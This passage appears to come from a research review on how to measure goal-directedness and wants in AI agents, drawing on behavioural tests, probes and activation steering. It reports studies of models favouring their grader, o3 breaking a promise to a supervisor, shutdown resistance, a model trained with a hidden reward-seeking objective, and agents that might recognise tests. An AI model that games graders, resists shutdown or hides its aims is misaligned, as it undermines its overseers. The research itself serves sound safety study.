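The researchers estimated ability by giving models each part of a task on its own. In the tower task, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. Averaging four readings halves the error. All eight models, which were current in early 2025, took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Its readings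 for two of the blocks differed by 0.12 cm, far less than the likely error of about 1 cm.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model sees how the parts fit together, and judging by the logs, the models nearly always did. It also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could make it measure less carefully. In terms of the bidding formula, a low score could come from a weak push towards building the tower or a strong push towards finishing quickly.

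### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. For example, one mouse might get a reward for reaching the cheese and lose a little with every step. A second mouse might have the same rewards, but also gain a point for each step closer to the cheese and lose a point for each step away. If both start five squares from the cheese, the extra points add up to five on every route that reaches it, however winding, so the shortest route is best for both mice. They would behave differently only in unusual circumstances, for instance if someone always took the cheese away just before they arrived. The first mouse would then have no reason to set out, while the second would still gain from getting close.

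Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, faces many ambiguities like this. An observer could also easily mistake a step towards a goal for the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome.

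Knowing the goal would not solve the problem, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to get better. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works for ordinary patients. Now the patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of them had before. The researchers describe two world models that agree on everything anyone has observed so far but imply different success rates with the new drug:

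| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, one world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, the other world model | 80% | 40% |

Two AIs, each with a different one of these models, would choose differently for the new patients, one picking B and the other A. Their past behaviour would be identical, because the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new blood pressure.

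Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In this example, the AI must believe that B's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's. Observing the AI in more environments can tighten these limits. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any choice if the AI learns that something has changed without learning what.

These limits assume that the AI pursues the goal the observer has in mind. If it pursues a stand-in, such as its own notion of health, the observer can't infer anything about its choices without also assuming a link between the two goals. For example, if the observer assumes that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's notion, the limits widen to 64 points lower and 82 points higher. With no such assumption, they are 100 points in both directions.

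### Changing what a model believes

Experimenters can sometimes change an agent's beliefs instead of relying on what it happens to do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, to find out whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader will reward. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, for instance during training.) The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

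The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos, that described what the grader and other parties preferred. Most of these preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents did not describe how AI systems behave, so the models could not copy behaviour from them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been a poor test, because a model might not believe it or might recognise the test and react to being tested.

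At first the documents covered only one party's preference, and this didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favoured a certain style, it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model that learns only the grader's preference may similarly infer that users want the same thing.

So the researchers made the preferences conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants a certain feature and users don't, and another copy learns the reverse. If the copies show the feature at rates $R_1$ and $R_2$, the difference in log-odds is

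$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers think this training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

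They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The growing tendency to side with the grader, mentioned earlier, appeared on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The versions' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

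Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. In a late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, so $\Delta$ is about 4.2. In an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so $\Delta$ is about 0.7. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty.

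This resembles outcome devaluation because the experimenters change what the model believes about its reward, and the model then has to act before any new reward can teach it what to do. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not produce such a large gap. But the method doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

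### Apparent self-preservation

Changing a model's instructions can be enough to test an explanation of its behaviour. According to *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This could mean that they want to stay on. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a simpler explanation.

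In their version, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro works through a series of maths problems by repeatedly requesting the next one. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut it down, before it has submitted its answers. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made that request immediately, and ran each variant 1,000 times:

| Situation | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdowns | 7% |
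| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

When the model disobeyed an instruction to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Handing in its answers made it indifferent to a shutdown, which should not have happened if it had valued staying on for its own sake. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearest instructions and when the shutdown came after the task. Palisade Research found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, but Palisade's wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tried it.

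One critic objected that the models may still reason that staying on is useful for finishing tasks, but care more about following explicit instructions. On this view, developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would be useful for some task. Nanda replied that the results show only reasoning about one particular task. They provide no evidence of a general tendency to stay on, but they don't rule it out.

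Under the bidding formula, perfect compliance can't settle whether a model has a push to stay on. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3%. Under softmax, a rate that low means that complying scores at least 5.8 points higher than resisting. This limits only the *difference* between the scores, so the push to stay on could be zero, or it could be substantial but outweighed by a stronger push to obey.

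### Which explanations remain

The tests remove different rival explanations:

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | A habit or stored value that ignores what the outcome is now worth |
| Contingency degradation | A habit that persists as long as reward follows the action |
| MEG | Chance, or a fixed movement, if the target varies |
| Comparison with ability | Failure due to lack of skill |
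| Conflicting beliefs about the grader and others | Serving users or developers, when the model sides with the grader |
| Clearer instructions, or shutdown after the task | A drive to stay on that overrides clear instructions |

An agent could defeat any of these tests if it recognised that it was being tested. This is partly why Arghal and colleagues examined their grid-world agent's activations as well as its moves. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. Training a model on documents makes it less likely to recognise a test, but only as long as it doesn't connect its new beliefs with an experiment.

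Even an agent that doesn't know about a behavioural test could pass it in more than one way. A big enough lookup table could pass every such test, and so could agents that want the same outcome but work differently inside. For example, a rat would stop pressing a lever for food that had made it ill whether it had a separate circuit for that food, as shard theory suggests, or shared machinery that assessed every food, as in Byrnes's model.

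## Tests inside language models

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it has separate circuits or shared machinery. With language models, they rely mainly on probes, which are small classifiers that read specific information from the activations, and on interventions like those used on the maze and *Sokoban* networks.

### From decoding to control

Such experiments can support a claim about wanting to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest, they may show that:

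1. a probe can decode information about an outcome
2. the model uses this information
3. editing the information redirects the model towards the edited outcome
4. the same edit works across many tasks

Decoding the cheese's location from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it, because the description of the maze already contains the location, and a powerful probe can compute things that the model never does. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can scramble it and see whether behaviour changes. But scrambling can also do general damage, so if the mouse starts to wander after an edit, the edit may have disrupted something unrelated to the cheese.

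Redirection is stronger evidence, because damage to a network rarely sends an agent to a place the researchers picked. The edit to channel 55 of the maze network gave partial evidence of this kind. But an edit that works in only one maze might have triggered a stored response. An edit that makes the model pursue the same outcome by different means in many situations suggests a reusable mechanism that pushes for that outcome, which Block's lookup table lacked.

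The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to know what it believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A representation that an earthquake has happened could be a belief, a goal or a supposition.

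Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Existing probes are best at recovering beliefs, like the second entry. To train a probe, researchers need examples labeled with the right answers. They can check whether a black piece is on a certain square of a game board, but they have no comparable way to look up a model's goal.

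### Maps and plans in a grid world

GPT-OSS-20B, the model in Arghal and colleagues' grid world, is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It receives the whole grid as text and chooses one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that tended to move up and to the right would have done much worse with the goal at the bottom left.

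Other grids contained a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71% against 76%).

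Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. If so, this would be a small example of the contextual pulls that shard theory describes. The model could also have misjudged whether it needed the key, which would be a false belief rather than a second goal. The number of pickups is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

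To test what the agent represented internally, the researchers trained probes to identify what was on each square. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. On 11 by 11 grids, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting maps were imprecise, but they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. They were less reliable about walls.

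On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these mistakes must fit the decoded map by luck. There are only four possible moves, and often two are good, so a map that misplaces the agent by a square or two will make some mistakes look sensible.

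They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that its later predictions couldn't depend on its earlier ones. From activations recorded before the model started to reason, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer plans, because a decoder that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct.

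After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the probes' maps fell from 75% to 60%, while the decoder's accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%. Predictions of five moves or more became worse. The activations just before the answer seem to contain less information about the grid and more about what to do next.

The results so far are good evidence of decoding and some evidence of use, but redirection mostly failed. Edits to single layers never changed the agent's move. The researchers also replaced activations in all layers at once, which shifted the probabilities of the moves, but only at the tokens (fragments of text) that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's description is close to giving it a different grid to read, so it reveals little about where the goal is represented or how it influences the agent's moves.

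### The belief–action gap

In October 2026, some of the same researchers went on to test whether the model's moves fit its own beliefs and values (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*). They recorded 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with 3,194 decisions, on a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

Probes supplied the beliefs, as probabilities $\hat{q}(s)$ for each state $s$ the agent might be in. Inverse reinforcement learning supplied the values. The researchers looked for a function $g(s)$ that made the model's actual moves as probable as possible, on the assumption that it prefers moves leading to states with higher values. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the belief–action gap is

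$$R = \max_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

This is how much value the agent expects to lose, by its own estimate, by taking action $a$ instead of the best one. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is on square A and a 20% chance that it is on square B. Going up leads to a state worth 1 from A and 0 from B, while going right leads to a state worth 0.5 from either square. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.5 for right, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.3.

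Even an agent with no gap may lose something because it is unsure where it is. In the example, it would do best to go up from A and right from B, which is worth 0.9 on average. Knowing its position would therefore be worth another 0.1. Adding this to the gap gives the total expected loss:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
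| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

For the first column, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning. Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its decoded beliefs and values, but those beliefs became vaguer. The probe's best guess at the agent's exact square was right 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. So the greater consistency did not come from the model working out its position more precisely.

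The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because it depends on values that the researchers inferred from the model's moves. On states left out of the fitting, the value function predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap before reasoning could mean that the model ignored its values or that the inferred values were wrong. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they inferred may not be the model's true ones.

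### When the model settles on a move

In a separate analysis of 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. They defined the commitment point as the point after which its choice no longer changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model's choice changed six times on average before then. When the reasoning also included a written decision, it almost always came after the commitment point, typically more than 500 tokens later.

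These changes of mind rarely followed the correction of a factual mistake. The researchers asked the model about the state of the grid at the same points, and any of its answers went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of 682 changes. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all its answers stayed correct. In three other cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway.

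Okcu and colleagues then tested what controls the choice. They gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, and made it answer at once. It gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the move that matched the grid. They also tested the effect of adding a single sentence. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, a sentence stating that the runner-up was correct switched its choice every time. At 95% or above, the sentence switched the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10%.

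Edits to the activations had far less effect. The edits covered the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure quite accurately how settled the choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Swapping in a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move, while swapping in all the activations for those 12 tokens worked in 21% of cases at the best layer.

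The edits do not support the idea that this is where the model's preference for a move pushes it to act, though the probe's results alone might have suggested it. A want has to drive behaviour, and if even a preference for the next step can be easy to decode and so hard to change, then decoding a goal is weak evidence that the decoded state drives behaviour. However, the probe measured how settled the choice was, while the edits tried to change which move the model chose. A direction can carry information about how settled a choice is without being an effective way to change it.

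Okcu and colleagues also stress that the failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use the information. The model can draw on everything it has written, so an edit to the last 12 tokens may leave hundreds of earlier ones that still point to the original move. Changing the text changes all of them at once. If so, the push towards a move may be spread over the written reasoning and the circuits that read it. It would then be just as real, but hard to change with small edits.

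The success of the transplanted text is also mixed evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. An agent that chooses moves for where they lead should notice when its reasoning is about a different position, but this one usually followed the transplanted reasoning, at least when it had no time to check. Text that controls an agent so easily works more like an instruction than a premise, and an agent can obey an instruction to go left without trying to reach the goal.

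### A rhyme chosen in advance

Other edits to language models have worked much better. Researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular concept. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

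Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. When the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the next line ended in that word 70% of the time, and the model usually changed the rest of the line to fit the ending. The edit worked only at the line break, where the planning took place. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar planning circuits in other language models.

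This is a fairly demanding kind of redirection, because the researchers changed only the destination and the model found its own way there, as the mouse did after the edit to channel 55. It also worked in many poems. The candidate words compete as well, since "habit" took over when "rabbit" was weakened. All three parts of the claim about wanting are therefore present on a small scale, but the outcome is a single word and the plan ends with the line. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may improvise the others or plan them in ways that their method misses.

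The same model also has features that inhibit other features. When asked which sport an invented person plays, it apologizes and says it doesn't know. The features that promote this reply are active by default when someone asks a question. When the question is about a famous athlete such as Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names inhibit these default features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for the invented person, the model made up a sport.

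This mechanism resembles the gate in the basal ganglia and, like the rats' reflexes, doesn't require an aim. The account is also incomplete. The researchers had to make these edits much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

### A model with a planted aim

Researchers deliberately created the case that comes closest to a lasting want, to practise auditing models for hidden objectives. They trained a language model on documents about an invented study, which claimed that reward models (the systems that score answers in training) have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and poems higher if they end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them.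 The model then began to exploit others that it had only read about, including the one for verses about the poem.

The model apparently combined a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models with its information about what raises those scores, as the runner did with the advice about stretching. A list of trained habits would not have spread to new biases in this way.

Researchers then found a feature that responded to documents about the invented study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones had similar effects in quite different tasks:

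| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an extra verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

The edit therefore works across tasks, which is the strongest kind of evidence on the list. Chalmers warns that a feature that is active whenever a model flatters people might only mark a disposition to flatter, not a concept of flattery. This worry is weaker here because the feature also responds to descriptions of the biases.

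When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, by contrast, the model said chocolate, mostly because of pathways unrelated to reward models. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, so the model seems to have acquired a habit alongside the general aim. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed its answer to "vegetables", so both the habit and the aim contributed. An observer could not have distinguished the two from the recipes alone.

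The experiment shows that training can produce a broad push with an identifiable internal basis, but not that ordinary training does so. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which makes a feature much easier to recognise. They would have learned more by redirecting the push than by suppressing it. They could have replaced one supposed bias with another and checked whether the model started to cater to the new one.

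### Reading preferences from choices

When no aim has been planted in a model, researchers can use the model's own choices as the right answers for a probe. Mazeika and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that offers a model two options at a time and uses its choices to estimate a utility for each option, a number for how much the model favours it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied this method to Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, using 6,000 tasks such as maths problems, requests for stories and harmful requests.

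They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility of a task from the activations $x$ after the model had read it:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

The weights $w$ form the "preference vector". For tasks outside the probe's training data, the correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It stayed above 0.8 in both models when the training data excluded an entire topic, such as coding.

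A probe could do this by recognising the kind of task, without detecting how much the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the preference changes but the task does not. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and over many such prompts the changes in score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, reversing the usual order. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal.

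The researchers added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma picked a given task between 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the edit's direction and strength, even though the edit never exceeded 6% of the activations' typical size. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The edit worked for both harmless and harmful tasks, and under six other personas.

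In terms of the bidding formula, the edit seems to change how much the model favours an option without changing the option's description, as the weak current did for the monkeys' juices. Since one vector covers every task, the result also looks more like Byrnes's shared assessors than a separate shard for each outcome. But a probe trained on all the tasks together can only find what they have in common, so separate circuits for maths and for stories could both feed into that shared vector.

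This evidence has several limits. The edit had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there, so accurate decoding again did not bring control. In Gemma, several unrelated vectors predict the preferences, and the preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones. It may therefore represent something broader than preference, such as general approval. Choosing between two tasks is also not the same as pursuing an outcome, and the experiment didn't put an obstacle in the model's way or change what the chosen task would lead to.

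### Letters, moods and the size of the edit

Critics also question whether the choices reveal stable preferences. Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Khan and colleagues that question format strongly affects what such studies measure. Format can also make the results of interventions misleading. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), researchers took a direction from multiple-choice questions in which, for example, A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then changed what the letters stood for and applied the same edit. On one set of questions about social norms, the edit's effect followed the original position in the list more than the meaning in all five new arrangements. Without this check, the edit would have appeared to control the model's judgement.

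Gilg and colleagues avoided the problem by presenting every pair in both orders and editing the activations for the tasks themselves. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also avoided it in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations for each emotion to get a vector. Then they asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair from a set of 64, and used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess.

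Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores, and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough to increase an even chance of being chosen to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the preferences also changed them the most.

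The model only had to state a preference here, and adding the "blissful" vector may make it write as a more agreeable character would. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises the related objection that an emotion in animals reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas these vectors change what the model writes without having all of these effects. The objection also matters for wanting, because a want should affect what an agent notices and keeps working at, not just what it says it would like.

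The size of the edit matters too. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as large as the model's typical activations, far larger than those needed in Gemma. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that, in choices involving pain and pleasure, adding a vector for how good or bad something is had almost no effect on the model's choice unless the addition was large. If a state normally drives a choice, small changes to it should usually make some difference, at least when the options are close. A state that matters only at extreme values raises the same doubt as the large edits to the *Heist* network.

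### A classifier for goals

A more ambitious idea is to detect goal-directedness without specifying the goal. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera tried this in 2024 by training classifiers on the activations of other models. Some of those models had received feedback often during training and others only rarely, and Xu and Rivera treated rare feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. This approach relies on examples rather than a definition of goals, so if the examples differ in some other way, the classifier will learn that difference instead.

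Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks with the same goal share a recognizable internal pattern. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

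The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, so the networks took no actions and had no outcome to pursue. The classifiers also took raw weights as input, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes. A classifier may therefore fail even if every network encodes its task in an orderly way.

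Still, the worry about different arrangements is sound. Gilg and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen with a version made sadistic by further training, and a probe trained on either one was useless for the other. A probe may therefore miss a goal that is arranged differently from those it was trained to detect. The goal could also be inactive. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which would be in a network's activations, from standing ones, which would be in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude. A standing want might not show up in the activations until something triggers it.

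### Goals outside the model

Part of a goal may lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that searches for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Its search is for cheese because the yellow things around it are cheese, which is a fact about its surroundings that no probe inside the mouse could detect.

Chalmers thinks interpretation can handle this. Researchers can take the environment into account, or describe the goal in terms that depend only on the inside of the system, such as "the yellow thing around here". An internal description like this is often enough to predict what an agent will do. It would predict that the mouse will go for yellow soap, which "wants cheese" would get wrong.

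With language models, the goal is often in the prompt, as in Christiano's example of the question about X or Y. In that case, a probe in GPT-OSS-20B finds the model's representation of a target that someone else chose. The agent's pull toward the useless key is more interesting because nobody asked it to collect the key.

### A character's goals

Language models learn from text written by and about people, and have to represent what those people want in order to predict what they will say. A model could represent these wants without having them, just as a novelist can keep track of what a murderer wants without wanting anyone dead. Sofroniew and colleagues say the assistant that users talk to is like a character in a story the model is writing. Their emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, no matter whose it is, and don't by themselves track how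 the assistant feels.

Increasing the preference vector in open-ended conversations made Gemma more evil under the evil persona, but with the ordinary assistant persona it changed the model's behaviour without changing how evil it was. The vector seems to promote whatever the current persona favours. The personas share some of this machinery, since a probe trained on any one of seven personas helped to predict the choices of the other six. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same across all the personas, but found no clear sign of the shared preferences one might expect if a single agent were playing every part.

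The novelist's own aims can override the murderer's, because the novelist decides what goes on the page and has no need to kill anyone. A language model that acts through a character has no such separation, so if the character decides to delete a file, the file is deleted. For predicting behaviour, how long the character lasts may therefore matter more than whether the goal belongs to the model or the character. A persona from a prompt disappears with the prompt, but the planted aim of pleasing reward models was active in every conversation the researchers tried, because training had made it part of the assistant.
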